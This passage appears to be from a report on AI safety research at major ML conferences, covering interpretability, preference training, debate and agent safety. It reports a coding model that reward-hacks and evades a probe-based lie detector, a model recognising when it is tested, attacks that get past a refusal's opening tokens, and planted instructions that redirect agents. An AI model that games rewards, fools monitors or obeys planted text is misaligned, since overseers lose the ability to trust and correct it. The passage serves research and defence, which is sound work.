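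The workshops most likely helped by preparing researchers for a demand that later came from elsewhere. When chatbots made safety urgent, some researchers already had methods, shared terms and experienced reviewers. A better test would be to follow the 29 papers from the NIPS 2016 workshop and the 22 from SafeAI to see how many reached a main track, and whether the people who wrote them stayed in the field longer than people who wrote similar papers but never attended. That comparison would still be imperfect, because people who go to a safety workshop probably already intend to work on safety.

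## Mechanistic interpretability enters the main track

Interpretability is the largest area of frontier safety research at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, with 657 (28%) of the 2,328 safety papers in the July 2026 count. Training methods for alignment come next with 457. Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness in 2023, when the first widely noted mechanistic interpretability papers appeared in the main track. Before that, mechanistic interpretability researchers had published mostly on blogs, forums and company websites.

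### Circuits in an online journal

In March 2020 Distill, an online journal for interactive articles on machine learning, began a series called Circuits. Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI wanted to examine individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The network has about 10,000 neurons, units that each add up signals from the previous layer and pass on the result. Distill described the series as "early stage exploratory research". Previous contributors to the series decided which new articles to include, and an outside editor stepped in only if they disagreed.

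In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) opened the series with three claims that they called speculative. The first was that networks consist of features, which are signals for something recognisable such as a curve or a floppy ear. The second was that features combine into circuits, so that a car detector, for instance, draws on detectors for wheels and windows. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, from a few simple features that recurred in several image networks.

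Their evidence for individual features was much better. To show that certain neurons detect curves, they generated images that excited each neuron as strongly as possible, and the images contained curves. When they rotated photographs that excited one neuron, its response weakened and the neuron for the next angle responded more strongly. Then they set the connections of a new circuit by hand, following their explanation, and it behaved much like the original. A handmade copy is unlikely to work unless its makers have understood something about the original, whereas the 2018 tests had shown that even an untrained network can produce a convincing saliency map.

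Other neurons were harder to explain. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, there are 25 possible connections to untangle. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks spread each feature over many neurons to store more features than they have neurons. They called this superposition.

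They knew that other researchers might find this work too qualitative to count as science, and replied that the discovery of cells under the microscope had been qualitative too. They also argued that claims about a circuit are easy to test, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when its connections change. Still, a conference reviewer would have found no benchmark or table of rival methods in these articles.

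Distill stopped accepting new work in July 2021. Its volunteer editors had sometimes spent more than 50 hours on one article and were exhausted. In a farewell statement that Olah helped draft, the editors argued that a journal's name did little to persuade conservative institutions to take unusual work seriously, and that most authors would do better to publish on their own (Distill, 2021). They accepted that peer review can catch errors and give junior researchers useful comments, but doubted that it was worth the effort.

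### From images to language

By then Olah had moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His group there began a new series, Transformer Circuits, with its own website. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. In the first paper, in December 2021, the group described mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering, like recovering readable source code from a finished program. According to *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field by Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), Olah had coined the term to distinguish this work from saliency maps.

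The best-known early finding was the induction head. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Given the sequence ABABA, an induction head attends to the tokens that followed A earlier and helps predict B. It uses the output of another head, which records at each token what the previous token was.

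Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023, most mechanistic research appeared on blogs, in chat groups, at invitation-only workshops or on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Some in the community opposed academic publication because they feared better understanding would help companies build more dangerous systems. Others wanted more contact with universities.

Two papers at ICLR 2023 reached a wider audience. In one, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. People solve such sums by subtracting 12 when the total exceeds 12, but the network had learned to turn the numbers into angles and combine them with trigonometry. The researchers recognised this method only after analysing the network's internal workings. The other paper studied how an existing language model processed ordinary sentences.

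### How GPT-2 picks a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary". OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and the small version has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Most of the team worked at Redwood Research, a non-profit safety laboratory. Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped to organise the safety workshops of 2016, was a co-author.

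The network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The team built 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates and measured how far the right name's score exceeded the wrong one's. The average lead was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (*e*^3.56 ≈ 35). The right name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. To find out whether GPT-2 does something similar, Wang and colleagues switched off individual heads. Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt later layers that rely on its usual value, so they replaced the output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ben gave a drink to". The average keeps information about the grammar but not about which names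 appeared or whether one was repeated.

They also developed path patching, which changes the signal along a single route through the network:

1. Run the network on the sentence about Mary and John.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save each head's output.
3. Run the first sentence again, but on the route from one chosen head to one later part of the network, substitute the saved signal.
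4. Measure how much Mary's lead shrinks.

If the lead shrinks a lot, the route carries information that the network uses. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first found the three heads that did most to raise the right name's score, then the heads that influenced those three, and so on. The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | What its heads do in the example |
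|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous token heads | Attach information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | Use that information to detect the repetition in another way |
| S-inhibition heads | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Look back at the names and copy "Mary" to the output |
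| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they look at |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the usual name movers are off |

The last two groups surprised the team. When they switched off all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They guess that GPT-2 learned this redundancy because parts of the network were switched off at random during training. They also speculate that the negative heads may keep the model from being overconfident.

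### The tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues set three conditions for a good explanation. Let *F*(*M*) be the average lead of the full network and *F*(*C*) the lead when everything outside the circuit *C* is off.

- **Faithfulness:** *F*(*C*) should be close to *F*(*M*). The difference was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full lead.
- **Completeness:** if the same set of heads *K* is removed from both, *F*(*C* \ *K*) should stay close to *F*(*M* \ *K*).
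- **Minimality:** every head in the circuit should matter. Each one changed the lead by at least 1% of its original value, once the team had removed a suitable set of other heads.

Completeness is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a network has two routes, each of which can find the right name. A researcher who discovers only one of them will get a perfect score for faithfulness. But if the researcher switches off that route, the full network can still find the name through the other one, while the explanation has no other route to use.

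Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so Wang and colleagues tested random subsets and whole groups. In those tests, the circuit stayed close to the full network. They then searched for the subsets that would separate the two most and found a largest gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original lead, so the circuit must leave out something important. A simpler version without the backup and negative heads was at least as faithful but failed the easier completeness tests too.

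They also used the circuit to make a prediction. If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting repetition, a second "Mary" should confuse it. When they added the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the drink, the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. An extra mention of "John" lowered it slightly, to 0.4%. The result supports their explanation, though they concede that someone could have found this way to confuse the model without knowing the circuit.

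The circuit covers only attention heads. GPT-2 also has layers called MLPs, and switching off every MLP after the first made the model fail the task. Wang and colleagues did not explain the MLPs' role. Their paper still gave reviewers more to judge than the Distill articles had, including percentages, a simpler circuit for comparison and a test that its explanation failed.

### Sparse autoencoders

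A circuit of heads doesn't solve the problem of polysemantic neurons. Since 2023 the most popular approach to that problem has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's signals as a combination of a few features. In its basic form it computes

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*) and *x̂* = *Df* + *c*,

and its training minimises the loss

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*.

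- *x* is the list of signals at one point in the network.
- *f* holds the strength of each feature. It is usually much longer than *x*, and ReLU sets negative values to zero.
- Each column of *D* is a feature's direction, the pattern of signals that the feature stands for.
- *x̂* is the reconstruction of *x* from the features.
- *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* are values that training adjusts.
- *λ* determines how heavily the loss penalises active features.

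The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction error and the second part penalises total feature strength. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features, "cat" with the direction (1, 0), "car" with (0, 1) and "dog" with (0.6, 0.8). It could reconstruct the signal (3, 4) exactly as 3 × cat + 4 × car or as 5 × dog. If *λ* is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours "dog". A researcher looking only at the two neurons would see both of them active and might conclude that the input contained a cat and a car.

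The loss does not require features to be meaningful to people. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and then name it, or have a language model do this. In October 2023, Anthropic reported features of this kind in a one-layer transformer. In May 2024, it reported millions in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

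The method suited conference papers because its results could be measured with two numbers, the reconstruction error and the count of active features. A student could change the penalty or the activation function, train the new version on a public model and show in a graph that it reconstructed the signals better with the same number of active features. Reviewers could judge such a graph as easily as a score on RobustBench. For 2024 alone, Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-ups to Anthropic's first report.

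However, a better graph doesn't guarantee a more useful tool. *EIS XIII*, a critique that appeared soon after the report on Claude 3 Sonnet, called Anthropic's examples cherry-picked and its claims oversold. It asked for evidence that sparse autoencoders could compete with other methods at finding and fixing faults.

### Workshops and the rift with older research

The ICLR papers appeared in the main track a year before mechanistic interpretability had its first workshop at a leading conference, ICML 2024. Earlier meetings were smaller or by invitation. Organisers may already be losing interest in the word "mechanistic", since none of the four NeurIPS 2026 workshops on interpretation or interpretability has it in the title.

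Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of neural networks since at least 2016. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at ACL's conferences. ACL added a main-track area for interpretability and analysis in 2020. When the mechanistic community moved from studying image models to language models, it mostly overlooked this work. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to natural language processing having lower status than computer vision. More than three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

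Probes illustrate the overlap. These are small classifiers trained on a network's internal signals, for instance to test whether the signals reveal a word's grammatical role. By 2019, language researchers had found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random signals than from trained ones, so a probe's success proved little without a careful comparison. Mechanistic researchers later adopted probes and faced the same criticism. In 2023 one language researcher joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

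The boundary was often social. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use:

- research that identifies causes and effects inside a network
- any research that looks inside a network
- any research by members of the mechanistic community
- all interpretability research, especially on language models

The GPT-2 circuit fits all four. If researchers have only matched an autoencoder feature with example texts, it doesn't fit the first, because nobody has shown what the feature causes. A 2022 guide by Nanda classed one technique for swapping signals as mechanistic, but didn't give that label to a well-known paper that used the technique to find and edit facts in a language model.

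Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older tradition, and some of their evidence for the quarrel comes from social media posts. The neglect was not universal, since Wang and colleagues wrote that path patching generalised a method that language researchers had published in 2020. Still, some of the growth may come from relabelling, because charities worried about catastrophic risks from AI gave millions in grants for mechanistic work, students wanted to do it, and researchers in the older tradition began to use the term for what they already did.

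The rift also affects the paper count. Mechanistic researchers preferred machine learning conferences to ACL conferences, despite invitations from BlackboxNLP's organisers, and the July 2026 count leaves out ACL conferences. Its 657 papers therefore include much of the new community's work but exclude most of the older community's. Not all of the papers are mechanistic. One researcher's reading list, *NeurIPS 2026 Interpretability Papers*, which covers the 2025 conference despite its heading, ranges from autoencoders and circuits to decision trees and faster calculation of SHAP values.

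### Doubts about the methods

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributions from many of the field's leading researchers, concluded that the field still had "considerable distance to cover" before reaching most of its goals. It divided reverse engineering into three stages: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does and testing the description. It identified open problems at every stage.

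The first difficulty is deciding which parts to divide a network into. Attention heads can be polysemantic too, and some features seem to extend over several layers, so a circuit made of whole heads, like the one in GPT-2, may divide the network in the wrong places. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem, but Sharkey and colleagues write that current methods of splitting networks lack a solid theoretical foundation. They also propose a demanding definition of understanding, under which researchers must be able to use their knowledge of a network to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal.

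In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on detecting whether a chatbot user wanted help with something harmful. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some containing unfamiliar jailbreaks. The test also included harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat a harmful instruction in capital letters without carrying it out.

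A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the network's original signals, was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected the autoencoder to do well on them, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. But a detector that used one autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training data, and one that used about 20 could but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

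The team deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It did find one use for them, which was revealing formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. A detector could have relied on these differences without learning anything about harm.

Simpler methods might have found those differences too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with simpler methods under difficult conditions, such as scarce data or wrong labels, and found that the autoencoders had no consistent advantage. The simpler methods were also about as good at exposing accidental patterns. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post on these results, they write that early gains kept disappearing when they looked for stronger alternatives, although they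 had wanted the autoencoders to do better. They also warn that a lower reconstruction error, which many papers had tried to achieve, may be a poor guide to practical value.

ICML accepted *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which reported a negative result, for its 2025 main track. The paper is not fully independent of the DeepMind study, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. Both studies gave the probes labelled examples of what to look for. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it could still help discover a problem that nobody has thought of. Neither study rules out this use, which is much harder to measure.

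### Results outside the conferences in 2025 and 2026

Much of the field's influential work is still published outside the main track. In March 2025 Anthropic described on its own website how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active first and then led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The experiment applies the same logic as path patching in GPT-2 to a far larger model. However, the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

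Other teams use blogs for results that they wouldn't submit to a conference. An April 2024 update from Google DeepMind contained replications, negative results and early findings that did not yet meet the team's standard for a paper. Smith and colleagues also thought their 2025 results were unsuitable for a paper. Such posts let other researchers learn of a failure within weeks and avoid repeating it, but readers have to do the checking that reviewers would otherwise do.

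The DeepMind team announced its next change of direction in two blog posts. In a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team had given up on fully understanding models. It now prefers tasks with a measurable result and a clear connection to safety. One of his examples was a Claude model that could recognise when it was being tested, where adding a simple signal to the model's internal activity had worked better than more complicated methods.

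The GPT-2 circuit remains a standard test case in 2026. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a May preprint, uses sparse features to study cases where the model gets the name wrong. It reports an accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' paper. The preprint probably uses a stricter test that requires the right name to beat every other word, since Wang and colleagues only compared the two names.

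The circuit has become less useful for testing AI agents that do interpretability research because it is so well known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, a March 2026 preprint, reproduces OpenAI's GPT-5's description of the circuit. The model named the main groups of heads and explained their roles, though it wrongly credited the discovery to Anthropic. An agent built on such a model could recall the circuit and appear to have discovered it.

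## Language models and the rise in safety papers after 2023

The share of frontier safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. This was the steepest rise, and it came more than a year after its most obvious explanation, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Much of the delay comes from the conference calendar.

### From ChatGPT to the 2024 conferences

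A paper counts towards the year in which its conference takes place, but authors have to submit it months earlier.

| Conference | Deadline for full papers | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | 28 September 2022 | two months before it |
| ICML 2023 | 26 January 2023 | 2 months |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 17 May 2023 | 5½ months |
| ICLR 2024 | 28 September 2023 | 10 months |
| ICML 2024 | 1 February 2024 | 14 months |
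| NeurIPS 2024 | 22 May 2024 | almost 18 months |

Researchers had at most two months to react to ChatGPT before the 2023 deadlines for ICLR and ICML, which supplied 51% of the three conferences' papers that year. They had less than six months before the NeurIPS deadline. Every deadline for the 2024 conferences left them at least ten months, which is enough to choose a question, run the experiments and write up the results.

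Researchers also needed a model they could study. ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's computers, and outsiders could only send it prompts. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, including chat versions with safety training, and let researchers download the parameters. University groups could now retrain a modern chatbot or examine its internal signals. The ICLR 2024 submission deadline was about ten weeks later.

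ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation for the rise in safety papers, although the timing fits. GPT-3 had been available since 2020, and companies were already publishing research on the safety of language models in 2022. Some of the increase also comes from robustness researchers whose work began to count as frontier safety when they switched from image classifiers to chatbots.

The change in subjects is better evidence that chatbots mattered. According to Silva and Oduro, interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, although the number of these papers rose from 19 to about 417. Work on attacking, constraining and testing models rose from 18% to 60%, or from six papers to about 770, and accounted for roughly three fifths of the total growth. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason, went from six papers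 to about eight. If general concern about advanced AI had driven the growth, it would probably have produced more of this theory too, unless reviewers kept it out.

### Four areas of language-model safety

Four areas that deal largely with language models make up 1,106 (47.5%) of the 2,328 safety papers in the July 2026 count of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The table also gives Silva and Oduro's totals, which cover ten venues but stop at 2025.

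| Area | Typical question | July 2026 count | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | How can training make a model do what people want? | 457 | 398 |
| Red-teaming | Which inputs make it misbehave? | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | Can a filter or other protection stop the harm? | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | How can people supervise work that they can't easily check? | 164 | 113 |

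Silva and Oduro found many more papers on red-teaming than the other count did, but far fewer on adversarial robustness. The two subjects together have 549 papers in their count and 584 in the other, so much of the difference probably comes from papers that one classifier labelled red-teaming and the other labelled adversarial robustness. Most of the work on alignment training builds on one method from 2022.

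### Training on human preferences

A newly trained language model continues text the way similar text continues in its training data. If someone types "How do I unblock a sink?", it may respond with more questions about plumbing, because web pages often contain lists of questions. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (NeurIPS 2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they addressed this problem by turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors.

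1. Contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored each reply, and training adjusted the first model so that it earned higher scores.

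Ranking is efficient because one ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and the predicted probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, this probability is 73%.

In the third step, a model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, the danger that Goodfellow had described at the 2017 alignment workshop. The team therefore subtracted a penalty:

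*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log [ π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*) ]

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and π_ref is the corresponding probability for the reference model from the first step. A larger *β* keeps the model closer to the reference.

Contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. In tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

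At NeurIPS 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed how to do without the reward model and the third step. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), was a runner-up for the conference's outstanding paper award. They started from the known solution to the penalised problem above. For the best possible model, a reply's reward equals *β* log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when someone compares two replies to the same prompt, so the model's own probabilities can stand in for the scores. For a preferred reply *w* and a rejected reply *l*, the loss is

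*L* = −log σ( *β* log [π(*w*) / π_ref(*w*)] − *β* log [π(*l*) / π_ref(*l*)] ).

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred reply a probability of 10% and the rejected one 20%, and *β* is 0.5. Real replies have far smaller probabilities, but the result depends only on the ratios.

| | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Rejected reply | 20% | 10% | 2.5% |
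| Loss | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. In outcome A, the preferred reply's probability has doubled and the rejected reply's has halved. The value inside σ is 0.5 × (log 2 − log ½) = 0.69, so the loss falls to −log(⅔) = 0.41.

Outcome B has the same loss, although the preferred reply is now half as likely as before training. The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, and the lost probability must go to other replies that nobody rated. Safety training can therefore make a model less safe. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, an ICLR 2025 paper, Noam Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach a Llama 3 model to refuse dangerous requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In many of the training pairs, both replies were refusals, so making one less likely also made the other less likely.

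DPO made alignment training much easier for universities. A student could download an open model and a set of human preferences, change the loss and compare the results with the original method. ICML 2024 published KTO, which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each reply, and NeurIPS 2024 published SimPO, which removes the reference model. Each new method had a score that researchers could compare with others, as in papers on robust accuracy.

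### Safety research or better products

That score is usually the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the new model's reply. Rafailov and colleagues, for instance, tested DPO on film reviews, summaries and chat. Its summaries were preferred to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the older method. A company selling a summarising tool would want this improvement even if it had no interest in safety.

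Such work arguably counts as safety research because alignment means doing what users intend, and a model that ignores its instructions fails to do that even on harmless tasks. Preference training also reduces some harms directly. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3. But when asked to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3, because the training had made it better at following instructions.

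Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, defended it in a January 2023 forum post. He argued that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study harder cases, such as tasks that people can't evaluate. He also thought its effect on the pace of AI progress had been modest, since companies would have found other ways to make models useful. Both claims are plausible, but the second is hard to test, and ChatGPT brought AI companies much money and attention soon after they adopted the method.

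A model can also serve its trainer's intentions at other people's expense. A government could hire raters who reject every reply that criticises it, and DPO would work just as well on their choices. In a related position paper, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann argue that the alignment community is "unintentionally building a censor's toolkit". The paper won ICML's 2026 award for position papers. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) praise its real-world evidence and note that its argument applies to any authority, present or future.

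Honest raters may still have different preferences. *Artificial Hivemind*, one of the best papers selected by NeurIPS (2025), collected 31,250 human judgements of replies to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models matched human ratings less well where people's preferences differed. The study also found that different language models gave strikingly similar answers to such requests. Training on preferences may contribute to this, since a single reward score cannot represent opposite tastes that are equally good.

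Silva and Oduro discarded papers in which safety was only a side note, but an author can easily describe a better chatbot as a better-aligned one in the abstract. A stricter test would count only papers that deal with cases in which pleasing the raters differs from doing what they want. It would include Razin and colleagues' paper, in which they found a method doing the opposite of its purpose, but exclude a paper on a new loss function that wins two more comparisons in a hundred. The number of papers on alignment training would probably fall considerably from 457, while the numbers for interpretability and oversight would fall less.

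### Debate before a weaker judge

Preference training needs raters who can recognise a good answer. A rater can compare two replies about a blocked sink, but may be unable to tell which of two long programs contains a hidden fault. If raters choose the program that looks better, training will favour programs that look good. Scalable oversight, a problem described in *Concrete Problems*, therefore became more urgent as models improved.

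One proposed solution is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which won one of the ten best paper awards at ICML 2024. The questions were about long stories, and each had one correct and one incorrect answer. Only the debaters could read the story, which imitated a future in which AI systems know more than their supervisors.

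Each debater argued for its assigned answer over three rounds. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that appeared in it. This gave the judge some verified evidence, although an accurate quotation can still mislead.

| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 88% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Khan and colleagues also tried a single adviser, which argued for the correct answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest. Both kinds of judge did better with a debate than with a single adviser, since an opponent can point out what an adviser leaves out.

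The most important result was that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Persuasive skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent, presumably because the story contained more evidence for the truth. This is encouraging because developers could train models to win debates without knowing the right answers themselves.

The experiment's judges were at a disadvantage only because they lacked a text, whereas a supervisor of a very capable system might have all the information and still not follow the reasoning. At NeurIPS 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate again helped when the judge could not see the source text. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, its advantage over letting the judge answer directly was inconsistent. Debate is therefore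 a promising way to give a supervisor missing information, but the evidence is weaker that it can make up for a supervisor's lack of ability.

### The first few words of a refusal

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, won an outstanding paper award at ICLR 2025. The researchers used 330 harmful requests to compare chat models with their versions from before safety training. At each position in a reply, they measured how much the two versions' next-token probabilities differed. The differences were large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

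An experiment showed why such a shallow change can look sufficient. A version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its replies with "I cannot fulfill" reduced the rate to 5.4%. The model had learned from ordinary writing that a text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Training that makes a refusal's opening words more likely can therefore produce a nearly perfect score on a safety test without changing much else.

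Once something got the safety-trained model past those opening words, the model often went on to give a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues argue that several apparently different attacks exploit this weakness. This weakness also helps explain why a little further training can damage a model's safety, since the largest changes during such training affected the first tokens.

One of the two remedies they tried was to train the model on replies that start to comply with a harmful request and then break off with a refusal, so that it learned to recover from a bad start. This cut the success rate of attacks that bypass the opening of a reply from between 42% and 57% to less than 5%, with little loss of usefulness. Some other attacks still worked in almost a fifth of cases. Attacks designed around the remedy may do better still, as they did against the failed image defences of 2018.

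The other remedy protects a model from harmful changes when a customer trains it further. Like the penalty in InstructGPT, it keeps the model close to the original, but it constrains the first few tokens of a reply much more tightly than the rest. When the researchers trained Llama 2 on harmful examples, the constraint reduced its rate of harmful answers from almost 90% to about 5%. This protects only against customers who have to use the developer's training service, because anyone who has downloaded the parameters can train them without the constraint.

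### Awards in 2025 and 2026

Two of the 29 papers that the three conferences honoured in 2025 and so far in 2026 were safety papers. The table includes runners-up and honourable mentions, but not position papers or awards for older work.

| Conference | Papers honoured | Mainly on safety or interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 3 outstanding, 3 honourable mentions | 1 |
| ICML 2025 | 6 outstanding | 0 |
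| NeurIPS 2025 | 4 best, 3 runners-up | 0 |
| ICLR 2026 | 2 outstanding, 1 honourable mention | 0 |
| ICML 2026 | 2 outstanding, 5 honourable mentions | 1 |

If safety papers were as likely as others to win, their shares of accepted papers in the two years would give them 19 × 6.1% + 10 × 8.3% ≈ 2 awards, which matches the actual count. The numbers are so small that one more or one fewer award would change the comparison, so the lists are not good evidence that committees favour or neglect the subject. NeurIPS has not yet announced its 2026 awards.

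The total also depends on borderline cases. *Artificial Hivemind* mentions long-term safety risks, but is mainly about the variety of models' answers. A runner-up at NeurIPS 2025 used Anthropic's interpretability research on superposition to explain why larger models perform better. At ICLR 2025, one winner studied how training on some examples changes a model's other answers, and another proposed a way to edit the facts that a model has stored. Adding all four would raise the total to six.

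Chance can play a large part in the committees' choices. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) explain that 12 committee members each received three candidates and normally advanced at most one. Seven advanced none. They call the process "inherently subjective". At ICML, Agarwal and colleagues started with 53 candidates and ensured that they covered all eight of the conference's main subject areas. This rule means that papers from smaller areas are considered, but it does not guarantee them an award.

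Safety research is now prominent enough at the main conferences for criticism of it to win prizes. ICML honoured four position papers in 2025 and 2026, and two of them criticise the field's priorities. One is Ball and Hackemann's, and the other, from 2025, argues that AI safety should put the future of work first. A third makes a similar complaint about deepfake research, which it says neglects the victims of fake intimate images.

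### Agents that act with tools

*The Obfuscation Atlas* by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues, the safety paper that ICML honoured in 2026, studies a model that writes code instead of answering questions. The model can earn a high reward by cheating, as the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems* could by closing its eyes. The researchers penalised the model whenever a linear probe, used as a lie detector, was triggered.

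Such a penalty could teach the model to be honest or to evade detection, either by changing its internal signals so that the probe no longer reacts or by changing what it writes so that the cheating looks acceptable. The team observed both kinds of evasion, as well as undisguised deception. They also proved that the usual training method does not directly push a model to manipulate its signals. A strong penalty for detected lies worked best when combined with a strong penalty for moving away from the original model, the same kind of restraint as *β* in InstructGPT. Agarwal and colleagues consider the results very useful for alignment research but find the talk of honesty and deception somewhat anthropomorphic.

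Agents also read text that their users didn't write. An assistant that answers email, for example, reads messages from strangers, which may contain instructions meant for the assistant. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo, published at NeurIPS in 2024, to test how agents handle such instructions. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as booking a trip or paying a bill, and 629 cases in which text has been planted to redirect the agent. Attacks succeeded against the best agents of that time in fewer than a quarter of cases, and adding a separate attack detector reduced the success rate to 8%. The same agents completed fewer than two thirds of the ordinary tasks even without an attack, so some attacks may have failed only because the agents weren't capable of carrying out the planted instructions.

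AgentHarm, a test from ICLR 2025, covers cases where users themselves ask for harm. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote 110 malicious multi-step tasks and scored both whether the agent refused and whether it completed the task. An agent that agrees to commit fraud but can't use the bank's website is less dangerous than one that can. Scoring completion also avoids a problem that Rando and colleagues found in chatbot tests, where judges often count any reply other than a refusal as harmful.

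Longer tasks also increase the chance of failures that a single-prompt test would miss. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, one of ICLR's two outstanding papers of 2026, found that models became much less capable and reliable when users revealed what they wanted over several messages. The paper is more about reliability than safety, but an agent that misunderstands its task can delete the wrong files even when nobody is attacking it.

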